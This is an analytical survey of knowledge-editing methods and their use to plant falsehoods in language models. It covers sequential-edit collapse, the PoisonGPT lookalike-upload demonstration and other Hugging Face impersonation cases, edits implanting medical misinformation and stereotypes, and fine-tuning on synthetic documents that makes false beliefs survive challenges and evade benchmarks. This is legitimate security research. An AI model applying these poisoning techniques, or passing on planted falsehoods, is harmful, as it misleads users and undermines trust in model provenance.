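Keeping a model up to date means editing it repeatedly as facts change. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the effects of repeated editing by applying CounterFact edits to the same model one at a time. They tracked whether new edits worked, whether earlier ones still held and whether the model could still do ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

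With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but the model gradually forgot earlier edits and facts about neighbouring subjects. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model forget almost everything. It failed the language tasks, and further edits no longer worked. With MEMIT, also applied one fact at a time, GPT-J lasted until about the 1,400th edit, and the model forgot about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT lost its ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

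Gupta and colleagues attribute both phases to drift. Each edit moves a layer further from its original weights while the rest of the network stays unchanged, until later layers can no longer use the edited layer's output. The measured distance from the original weights rose steadily, then jumped at the collapse.

Some of ROME's jumps came from a single edit rather than from accumulated changes. When the researchers applied the edit that had broken a model to a fresh copy, it broke that copy too. These disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. Under MEMIT, the edit that finally broke the model did not break a fresh copy, so the accumulated changes were responsible.

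In a follow-up, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the disabling edits to ROME's code, which does not match its published formula. In two places where the formula has the averaged key *k\**, the code used the key of the bare prompt, *k°*, instead:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk^{\circ})\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k^{\circ}}$$

If *k\** is used everywhere, the denominator is always positive because *C* is positive definite. If two different keys are used, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the correction extremely large.

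After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the corrected version, r-ROME, scored 97.9% on efficacy and 96.2% on generalisation, against 62.4% and 59.1% for the original code. But its specificity was only 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model. According to the paper, the correction removed the sudden collapses but not the slow drift.

It also doesn't make every fact easy to plant. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested a similar fix, C-ROME, on facts whose edits used to break models. The averaged key for these subjects differs so much from the key in a plain prompt that the edit works only if random text precedes the prompt. With that text added, the edited GPT-J gave the new answer to every edit prompt but to only 33% of the rephrased ones.

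### Confining edits to unused directions

A bug fix cannot stop drift, because every correction changes the layer's response to some stored keys. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed to prevent this altogether by requiring the correction to satisfy Δ*K₀* = 0. Then (*W* + Δ)*K₀* = *WK₀*, so the layer returns exactly its old output for every stored key. Such a correction lies in the null space of *K₀*, which means it acts only on directions that no stored key uses.

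AlphaEdit finds those directions from the eigenvectors of *K₀K₀ᵀ*. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the stored keys use one direction. The method keeps only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and builds a projection matrix *P* that removes all the others from a key. The correction is

$$\Delta = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

where *K_p* holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits leave those alone too. MEMIT's *C₀* has disappeared from the formula, since the projection is supposed to protect the old facts by itself.

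Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, 94.2% generalisation and 67.9% specificity. On the same sequence, MEMIT reached 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%.

The guarantee depends on projecting edits into a true null space. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that *K₀K₀ᵀ* normally has full rank, which means that the stored keys use every direction at least a little and the true null space contains only zero. AlphaEdit's "null space" is therefore a set of rarely used directions. They measured the leakage, the size of (*W* + Δ)*K₀* − *V₀*, over 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B. It should have stayed at zero, but it grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's.

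In the two-dimensional example, a method designed to protect old facts can do worse than one that only limits the damage. Suppose the editor treats the rare direction as empty and makes the whole change there. The output for the common key doesn't move, but the output for the rare key moves by 2, compared with 1.6 under ROME. The total squared error over the five stored keys rises from 3.2 to 4.

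### Does AlphaEdit fail at 5,000 edits?

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and obtained almost the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity after 2,000 edits. When they continued to 10,000, efficacy had dropped to 48% or 49% in all four models by 5,000 edits, again no better than chance. LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. The model also became worse at telling harmful requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that sound alarming.

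Other results suggest that 5,000 edits may not be a fixed limit. Efficacy in GPT-J rebounded in this study from 48.3% at 5,000 edits to 97.8% at 10,000, though Suresh and Hariharan say this may be an artefact. The BetaEdit paper reports 95.9% for AlphaEdit in GPT-J after 5,000 edits made one at a time, using a stricter test. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) report 97.1% in GPT-2 XL after 5,000 edits in ten batches of 500, where the reproducibility study found 49.2%. The evidence of a breakdown is stronger for LLaMA3-8B, where AlphaEdit had also failed by 5,000 edits in the BetaEdit experiments.

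AlphaEdit does not work well in every kind of model either. Suresh and Hariharan got 99.8% efficacy in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% in Gemma2-2B and 48.9% in Phi3-3.8B, which had scored 46.4% before any edit. They suspect that Gemma's extra normalisation step after the MLP layer rescales the planted value, and that Phi3's combined weight matrices interfere with the method's search for the right key, but they did not confirm either explanation.

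Edited models often wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when efficacy was near 99%, which is more worrying for the published scores. The released code for generating text is also faulty, but replacing it did not fully solve the problem. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine how much of the incoherence came from the editing.

### How far the newest methods go

BetaEdit changes AlphaEdit by putting the penalty for disturbing old facts back into the objective and by extending the projection to cover earlier edits, recomputing it about every 1,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact after edits made one at a time, for three methods that all protect earlier edits in some way. Here an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

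| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
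| Qwen3-4B | BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |

All the methods work at 300 edits, but only BetaEdit works in all three models at 10,000. Even then it does considerable harm. In LLaMA3-8B, the share of neighbour prompts answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. Strict scoring made the figure low even before editing. The same experiments also support MEMIT's soft fit, because EMMET, which extends ROME's exact constraint to batches, scored zero on CounterFact in all three models by 5,000 edits.

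*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), by the same three researchers and others, explains why editing in sequence does much more damage than editing in one batch. It derives limits on how far the weights can grow as edits accumulate. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number if each edit protects the keys of earlier ones. For a single batch, the limit stays constant however many facts the batch contains.

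In a single layer, editing facts in sequence can also give exactly the same result as editing them in one batch. The batch solution depends on the edits only through two sums, one of the products *kkᵀ* and one of the products *rkᵀ*, where *k* is a fact's key and *r* is its gap measured against the original weights. An editor can add each new fact to these sums and arrive at the same matrix as if it had edited all the facts together. For MEMIT's chain of layers, the match is only approximate because changes to early layers alter the keys at later ones.

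With this approach, MEMIT made 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, after which the model gave the new answer to 91.3% of edit prompts and 49.0% of rephrased ones. Its MMLU score fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% at the end. When the same researchers ran ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit one edit at a time on LLaMA3-8B, both methods failed after about 2,000 edits.

Other methods get further by editing in moderate batches. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, used two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, to make 20,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100. Both rescale the gradients behind each edit using running averages over all edits so far, and performance collapsed without this step. Early edits helped later ones by making the averages more accurate. But RLEdit scored zero by 5,000 edits in the BetaEdit tests, which edited one fact at a time, so the number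 of edits a model can withstand means little without the batch size. A different method, from *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), changes only a sparse set of components linked to each fact, and kept scores on MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K intact through 3,000 successive edits.

### What a large set of falsehoods costs

Much of this research addresses the drift that accumulates when a model is edited in sequence. A company that maintains a model must edit this way because it cannot know next year's facts. Someone with a finished list of false claims can insert them all at once, which avoids most of the drift. MEMIT could already do this with 10,000 claims in 2022.

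A handful of edits barely reduces a model's general ability, apart from rare edits in ROME's original code that disable the model. For larger sets, the damage depends heavily on the method. In the BetaEdit experiments, LLaMA3-8B scored 57.0 on MMLU after 300 single edits without protection for earlier edits, and 60.1 with it. After 2,000 edits, the scores were 10.0 and 59.8. Damage to neighbouring facts is harder to avoid. Even when inserted in a single batch, 10,000 falsehoods lowered GPT-J's specificity by about ten points.

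Planting one false claim about each of a thousand subjects is easier than planting a detailed false biography of one person, because locate-and-edit methods derive the key from the subject's name. Two claims about the same subject therefore share a key but need different values, and the least-squares fit produces a compromise between them. CounterFact spreads its edits over many subjects, but a disinformation campaign might want many false claims about one politician or company. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduced a method, RoSE, for edits that share a subject, but its overall score in Llama-3.1-8B still fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

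## What did the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration show?

In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security planted one false fact in GPT-J, named the edited model PoisonGPT, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that looked like the original developer's. The project showed that a small company could make and release such a model using published tools. It is much weaker evidence that people would mistake the copy for the original, or that benchmarks cannot detect an edit.

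### From GPT-J to "EleuterAI"

Mithril announced the project in a blog post, *PoisonGPT*, in which Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that wants a chatbot to teach history. The school chooses GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released, downloads what it believes is the original, and gives that copy to its students.

Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make a single edit, with "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject and Yuri Gagarin as the new object. Gagarin, a Soviet cosmonaut, was the first human in space but never went to the moon. The subject is unusual for ROME because it is a description, not a name. ROME takes the key at the subject's last token, which here is "moon".

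When a user asked who was the first person to set foot on the moon, the edited model named Gagarin. The question doesn't contain the edited phrase, but it means almost the same thing and also ends in "moon", so it probably produces a similar key. The model answered a second question correctly. The blog post shows only these two answers, though it linked to a demo readers could try.

The company then registered an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h", and uploaded the model there under the original's name, gpt-j-6B. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account, so the genuine files were never at risk. Vice reported in *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) that the fake page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page did not mention the false fact. Mithril had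 exchanged messages with Hugging Face beforehand but had not told it about the planned upload.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after the blog post appeared. Huynh and Hardouin later added a note explaining that the company did so because they had publicly admitted the model was malicious. The takedown is therefore not evidence about whether Hugging Face could have found the edit by itself.

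The note sent readers to a second copy under the company's own name, Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B*, which was still public in March 2026. Hugging Face's scanner marks its three weight files "Safe", but the scanner checks for code that could harm the user's computer, not whether the model's answers are true. The repository has no README, the file that normally describes a model, so a visitor who hasn't read the blog post gets no warning about the Gagarin falsehood.

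### Just over forty downloads

People downloaded the model from the lookalike account just over 40 times. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive at the time, told Vice that these people almost certainly knew about the tampering and wanted to study it. Huynh thought it very unlikely that anyone had dropped the "h" by accident or was using the model in a real product, and called the consequences minor. Huynh's guess is plausible because the page carried a warning, though Huynh had an obvious reason to play down the harm.

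We can't infer from the number how many people a lookalike name would deceive, because a real attacker would not have wanted the warning or the publicity. The warning may have put some visitors off, and the publicity may have brought in others who would never have found the page.

The blog post was much more pessimistic than Huynh's emails. It described a scenario in which a state or other malicious organisation could push a poisoned model to the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard, with effects serious enough to destabilise democracies. It also invited readers to join the waiting list for AICert, Mithril's planned tool for proving which data and code produced a model. This commercial interest is a reason to check the post's broader claims, particularly the one about benchmarks, though anyone could confirm the edit itself by downloading the weights and asking the model about the moon.

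Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, raised the same conflict of interest in comments to Vice. Tousignant said that intentionally deceptive content broke the site's rules, that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement and that existing procedures limited how far such a model could spread. But Tousignant agreed that provenance was a key issue and that current ways of examining models could miss important behaviour.

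Tousignant thought the real lesson of Mithril's demonstration was how little users can find out about training data. This only partly fits the case. Complete documentation of GPT-J's training data would not have revealed the false claim that Gagarin landed on the moon, because ROME added it after training. Tousignant also asked for a verifiable connection between the data and the finished model, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

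### One score on a test of hateful text

Huynh and Hardouin wrote that standard benchmarks did not detect their model. Their evidence is one comparison on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can distinguish hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones. The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. They concluded that if GPT-J passed a given threshold, PoisonGPT would pass it too. The threshold was for a hypothetical hub that tests models before accepting them, so PoisonGPT did not get past any real check.

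ToxiGen is unrelated to the moon landing, so the score would have barely changed whether or not the edit worked. A few ROME edits wreck the model, and the comparison is better evidence that this one did not. But that evidence is limited because the blog post gives only the difference between the two scores. If both models scored close to chance, a badly damaged copy could have matched the original.

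The four usual measures of an edit make the gaps easier to see:

- **Efficacy and generalisation:** Huynh and Hardouin published one false answer and no success rate over a set of rephrased questions.
- **Specificity:** They tested no set of related facts, such as who was the second man to walk on the moon.
- **Portability:** They did not report asking which country landed people on the moon first, or what Neil Armstrong is famous for. ROME's edits tend to work in one direction, so the model may well have gone on connecting Armstrong with the landing.

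The blog post nevertheless asserts that the model stays accurate on every prompt except the target. One correct answer cannot establish that, and "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the paper that introduced ROME, had reported some damage to neighbouring facts in GPT-J. The project also did not test detection in the ordinary sense, by giving someone both models and asking which one was edited.

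Later accounts made the result sound stronger. MITRE includes PoisonGPT as a case study in *ATLAS* (2020), its regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It correctly names ToxiGen as the only test, but infers from the 0.1% difference that the model's behaviour can be difficult to detect. The security company Barracuda, in its own *PoisonGPT* (2025), described the single test as "standard AI benchmarks". It also wrote that Mithril had taught the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which the original post gave only as an example of what ROME can do.

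PoisonGPT isn't good evidence for the broader claim, but the claim may still be right, because any benchmark tests only a tiny share of what a model can state.

### The edit does not need the false name

Huynh and Hardouin describe impersonation as an optional step. Someone can release an edited model under any name, and a lookalike page can host an unedited model or no working model at all. Checking the spelling of "EleutherAI" lets a user avoid the impostor, but it does not help when an unfamiliar account releases an edited model under its own name.

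Another case in MITRE's catalogue also combines a false identity with an edit, and it gives better evidence that a false identity can deceive people. In *red teaming with ml models* (2023), a security researcher who writes as 5stars217 describes registering organisation accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real companies, expecting this to make uploads look more credible. Employees of several of those companies then asked to join, believing the accounts were official. As the owner, the researcher could see and alter any models the employees uploaded there. MITRE calls this organisation confusion. The researcher doesn't say how many people asked to join, but they did so without any publicity sending them there, and there is no comparable evidence for PoisonGPT's false identity.

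The edit was a small part of the demonstration. To illustrate what an intruder could do inside a company's systems, the researcher used EasyEdit, an open-source editing toolkit, to change the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney in the open-weight model Llama-2-7B, using MEND rather than ROME. In the post, the researcher declares the attack demonstrated but reports no measurements and doesn't describe anyone outside the demonstration using the edited model.

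In a follow-up, *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), 5stars217 worried less that malicious models exist than that features of the hub lead people to run them. One bad file among many does no harm if nobody uses it. The researcher ranked the way organisation accounts work as the biggest of these problems.

The weakness was known before PoisonGPT. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (March 2023) found that few organisations on Hugging Face had verified their identity by showing that they controlled a matching web domain, so users had no good way to tell a genuine but unverified account from an impostor.

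Lookalike names are also harder to detect among models than among ordinary software packages, where a small change to a known name is a warning sign. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of naming habits, points out that people normally make small changes when naming models, since a variant often keeps most of its parent's name. Existing detection tools would therefore miss some impostors. The study could not cite a real case of such impersonation on Hugging Face at the time.

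Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a misspelled name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that outsiders could re-register account names that earlier owners had abandoned. Software that fetches a model by name alone could then receive the new owner's files. Unit 42 told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem, but warned that anyone who relied on names alone was still exposed.

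### What a lookalike page did in 2026

A case from May 2026 better shows how visible an impostor can become. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An account called Open-OSS then published a repository with the same model name and a nearly identical description. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* that the Open-OSS repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. It showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

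The repository contained ordinary malware. Its instructions were to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and other data. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

HiddenLayer considered the download and like counts almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 likes, 657 came from accounts whose names fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. According to heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the attackers probably made some of the downloads themselves to raise the page's ranking. The figure of 244,000 is therefore not a count of victims, and its ratio to PoisonGPT's 40 is meaningless. But the fake page reached the top of the trending list in less than a day. Huynh and Hardouin had imagined something similar in 2023, though on a leaderboard that ranks models by test scores, which automated accounts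 could not raise in the same way.

The case is an imperfect guide to what would happen with an edited model. HiddenLayer could read the malicious script and watch what the program did, but a fact edit adds no code to the files, and the downloaded model works. A fake page with edited weights might therefore stay up longer. It would also be less useful to its maker, at least in the short term, because stolen passwords can be used immediately, while a planted falsehood has no effect until someone asks the relevant question and believes the answer.

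### Has anyone released an edited model maliciously?

The documented cases are demonstrations by researchers. In September 2025, Barracuda wrote that there had not yet been a confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public.

MITRE's records are consistent with this. Its catalogue distinguishes exercises from incidents, and the July 2026 version lists both PoisonGPT and the organisation confusion case as exercises. It also lists a 2025 incident in which the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face, but those contained malware, not planted falsehoods. MITRE also grades attack techniques by maturity. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes MITRE's data, listed model poisoning as "demonstrated", while MITRE grades some other techniques as "realized".

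The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. For a case to come to light, someone would have to receive the false answer, notice that it was false and suspect tampering. Language models make many factual mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them, so a user who read that Gagarin had walked on the moon would probably assume it was an ordinary error. The public knows about PoisonGPT because its creators described it in a blog post.

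The lack of reports may also mean that few edited models are in circulation. Youssef and colleagues argue that editing should attract malicious actors because the tools are cheap, widely available, effective and hard to notice. Most of that was already true in 2023, yet the malicious uploads described here carried malware. Attackers can make money from stolen passwords, and someone who wants to spread a false claim can post it online without waiting for strangers to download a model and ask about it. These are guesses about motive, and user complaints are a poor way to test them. A useful estimate of how many edited models are in circulation would require examining the weights that people upload.

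## How well do implanted falsehoods hold?

To mislead people in ordinary use, a planted falsehood has to hold up when they reword their questions, ask follow-ups, dispute the answer or write in languages other than English. It may also have to survive further training by whoever downloads the model next. Falsehoods planted with locate-and-edit methods often survive rewording, but they hold up much less well when the model has to reason from them. Falsehoods planted by fine-tuning on many varied documents hold up better under that kind of reasoning.

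### Everyday myths and specialist claims

CounterFact's false statements are mostly arbitrary, but *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EditAttack, a dataset of claims that someone might want to spread. It has 868 everyday falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and 100 specialist ones from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". It also has 127 stereotypes about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability.

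The researchers tried 100 of the everyday claims and all the specialist ones on five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with putting the false statement in the prompt. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the planted one. The table shows the percentages for ROME. The portability questions covered only other names for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines.

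| Model | Everyday: efficacy | Everyday: generalisation | Everyday: portability | Specialist: efficacy | Specialist: generalisation | Specialist: portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
| Alpaca-7B | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |

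Most of these scores are far below ROME's near-perfect results on CounterFact, partly because the model had to produce the planted answer, which CounterFact's test does not require.

Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist falsehoods are harder to plant. ROME's efficacy was clearly lower for specialist claims only in Llama3-8B and Mistral v0.2. Alpaca and Vicuna gave the planted answer slightly more often for those claims. Portability was lower for specialist claims in all five models, but some of the questions used to test it were poor. After an edit about tachyons, the test question was about what "hypothetical particles" decay into, a much wider category than tachyons. After an edit about cytoplasm, it was about "cell gel".

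The everyday claims may also have been easier to implant. Many are familiar myths, such as that breast milk cures pink eye, so the training data probably already linked the subject to the false answer. The wording of some rephrased questions also made the false answer more likely. For example, an unedited model could fairly answer "What is claimed to be contained in vaccines?" with "microchips". Before any edit, Llama3-8B gave the target answer to 10% of the rephrased everyday questions.

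Putting the false statement in the prompt had higher efficacy than ROME on everyday claims in every model except Llama3-8B. Fine-tuning's efficacy ranged from 29% in Mistral v0.1 to 88% in Llama3-8B. In Llama3-8B, fine-tuning also carried over to other names better than ROME did, with 86% versus 72% for everyday claims and 62% versus 29% for specialist ones. But the study did not measure damage to neighbouring facts, the test that single-layer fine-tuning had failed on CounterFact.

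The researchers told the models to reply with a word or short phrase, with no added context. This made the answers easy to score, but the test could not detect when a model would have contradicted itself in its next sentence.

### One stereotype and many guesses

The stereotype edits use questions that don't give enough information to answer. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the model has to give the gender of the one who struggles with maths. The right answer is that the gender can't be determined. ROME raised the share of stereotyped answers in Llama3-8B from 44% to 92% for gender (25 items) and from 14.8% to 100% for race (27 items).

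A single edit also changed answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues inserted five stereotypes of each type, one at a time, and averaged the results. After a gender edit with ROME, Llama3-8B gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender. The effect varied widely among the five stereotypes, with standard deviations of up to 15 percentage points. Putting the stereotype in the prompt instead had much less effect on other questions.

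The paper calls this a catastrophic loss of fairness, but its bias score counts any definite answer as biased, whichever person the model picks. After an edit that implanted the stereotype that secretaries are women, Llama3-8B changed its answer from "Neither" to "Husband" when asked which member of a married couple was the abuser. This change has little to do with the stereotype. The edit had replaced "unknown" with a definite answer, which may simply have made the model more likely to guess. Such guesses can still do harm, as when the same edited model answered "Black" when asked the race of a clothing thief in a story that gave no clue.

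### False facts about drugs and diseases

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) tested claims with more obvious consequences. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate 1,025 false biomedical facts, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it actually lowers blood sugar. A doctor checked 50 and found 47 fully consistent with the intended claim. The edits use ROME's formula to change one matrix, about 1% of the weights. The researchers applied them to GPT-J, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Meditron-7B, a version of Llama-2 further trained on medical text. The edits beat fine-tuning on efficacy, generalisation, specificity and portability.

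An earlier version of the study, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), gives exact rates for GPT-J on a slightly different set of 1,038 facts. Before the edits, the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in 2.4% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 99.7%, and in 95.0% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. CounterFact uses the same kind of lenient comparison.

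In the 2023 version, GPT-J also wrote freely about each subject. After an edit to a fact about nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, the model consistently described it as a treatment for high blood sugar. Across all the facts, the text written after the edit was closer in meaning to the false claim than the text written before it in 79.8% of cases. An edit that changed the wording at random would score about 50% on this measure, so the effect is smaller than it looks.

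The 2024 study came closest to testing whether a planted fact affects reasoning about a patient. Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false facts related to questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination and edited them into Llama-3-8B. The edited model answered only 36.0% of the questions differently from the original, although each question had a false fact written for it. The different answers were not necessarily wrong, and the figure does not separate changes caused by the false fact from changes that any edit might cause.

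The study also reports that the falsehoods persist over time. The researchers asked about a planted fact again at the end of a conversation, after some unrelated questions, and the model still gave the false answer. This is expected, because a conversation does not change the weights. It is not evidence that an edit survives further training.

### Can the model use the false fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) designed much harder tests. They define "belief depth" as how closely a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. A deeply planted fact should affect related tasks and survive challenges, and the model's hidden states should represent it much as they represent true facts.

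They chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility. At the mild end, the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. At the other end, gravity follows an inverse cube law. Each fact came with a story several paragraphs long about a world in which it was true. The researchers planted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and compared three methods:

- **System prompt:** Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the model of the false fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
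- **Weight editing:** They broke the story into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT.
- **Fine-tuning on synthetic documents:** They trained the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and similar texts that supported the story, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, which hotter ovens would affect, and roughly estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The estimate takes several steps of reasoning because oven temperature affects how long ovens last, and therefore how much they cost to maintain. A second model judged whether each response fitted the true or the false temperature,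 and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses from the scores.

The system prompt and the synthetic documents both affected the model's answers on these tasks, but AlphaEdit largely failed, often planting one aspect or consequence of the story without the rest. This fits an earlier comparison by Yao and colleagues, in which models edited with ROME and MEMIT missed nearly half of the questions that depended on an edited fact.

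The next tests challenged each model on the planted claim. In one, the system prompt warned that the model had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a text that stated the claim. In a third, another model argued against the claim for four turns. Only the fine-tuned model usually kept to the false claim, often defending it with details from the invented story.

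One planted story said that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they had rejected it. Given the warning, the fine-tuned model still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models said it had been defeated. But AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests, even those without a challenge, so its failures here do not show that a well-planted edit fails when a user objects.

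The comparison also put weight editing at a disadvantage. AlphaEdit links a subject to an object, and it works best when both are short. A claim about the margin in a Kansas referendum is long and hard to connect to the other claims in the story. The researchers tried several ways of splitting up the stories, and inserting more versions of each claim did not consistently help. Even so, the result applies to detailed stories, and inserting a claim like Mithril's about Gagarin is a simpler task.

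Fine-tuning had limits too. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues found this weakness mainly in claims that contradict basic knowledge. The Gagarin claim is probably one of these, so even a much more thorough method might not have made it withstand questioning.

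They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to tell true statements from false ones. For most facts planted by prompting or fine-tuning, the probes classified the false version as true and the true version as false. A stricter probe could still pick out most planted facts, but not the most plausible ones planted by fine-tuning.

### Why varied documents work better than one sentence

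One experiment counts against the simple explanation that AlphaEdit and fine-tuning give different results because editing changes the weights too little. Slocum and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with rank-one adapters, which limit the change in each affected matrix to the same simple form as a ROME edit. After one pass through the documents, the false facts held much less well than with larger adapters, but after ten passes they held strongly.

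The variety of the training text seems to matter more. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. A model trained on paraphrases of a single story did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that required it to use the fact.

This helps explain the pattern in the editing results. ROME searches for a value that makes one answer likely after one prompt, and the search doesn't require the model to change its answers about the fact's consequences. An edited model can therefore score well on rephrased questions but poorly on questions about what follows from the fact.

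### Longer reasoning and web search

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could expose a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues tested this with synthetic-document fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, using six false facts. They prompted it to reason in more steps, more rigorously or for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and to look for contradictions with other facts. None of these prompts consistently reduced the false answers. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One response included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still recommended 450°F.

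Beyond 1,200 tokens the model mostly repeated itself, so the experiment is weak evidence about newer models that can reason usefully for much longer. It also did not test weight edits, which might well hold up less well, because a model that reasons about the consequences of an edited fact is likely to reach one that the edit left unchanged. But if the planted answer comes first, the reasoning may build on it.

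Access to outside evidence made a larger difference. When the researchers gave fine-tuned models a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, false answers fell substantially. When they gave the original model a search result that supported the false story, it often adopted the falsehood. The models' answers mostly followed the search results, so web search helps if the model uses it and it returns a reliable page.

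Han and colleagues recommend checking medical answers against a source such as PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They also warn that a manipulated model with access to a database might still direct users to the wrong information, and that a busy clinician might miss a subtle difference from the guidelines. They did not test how often this happens.

The same tendency to accept new information can also help a falsehood spread. Youssef and colleagues describe an experiment in which edited models, trained further to be more persuasive, talked to unedited ones. The unedited models picked up the false claims more often as the conversations went on. The claims lasted longer when the unedited models could look up their chat histories later.

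### An edit made in English

A falsehood inserted in English may not hold in other languages, because the model may not store each fact in a form independent of language. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested English edits to Llama-3.1-8B. On the CounterFact dataset, the editing method AlphaEdit made the false answer more probable than the true one in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German. The figure was 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

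ROME's results are harder to interpret because its edits did not work reliably even in English, the language in which they were made. On the same test, it scored 50.8% in English, 72.6% in German and 33.6% in Chinese. MEMIT scored only 5.2% in English in this setup, so its results show little about whether edits carry over to other languages.

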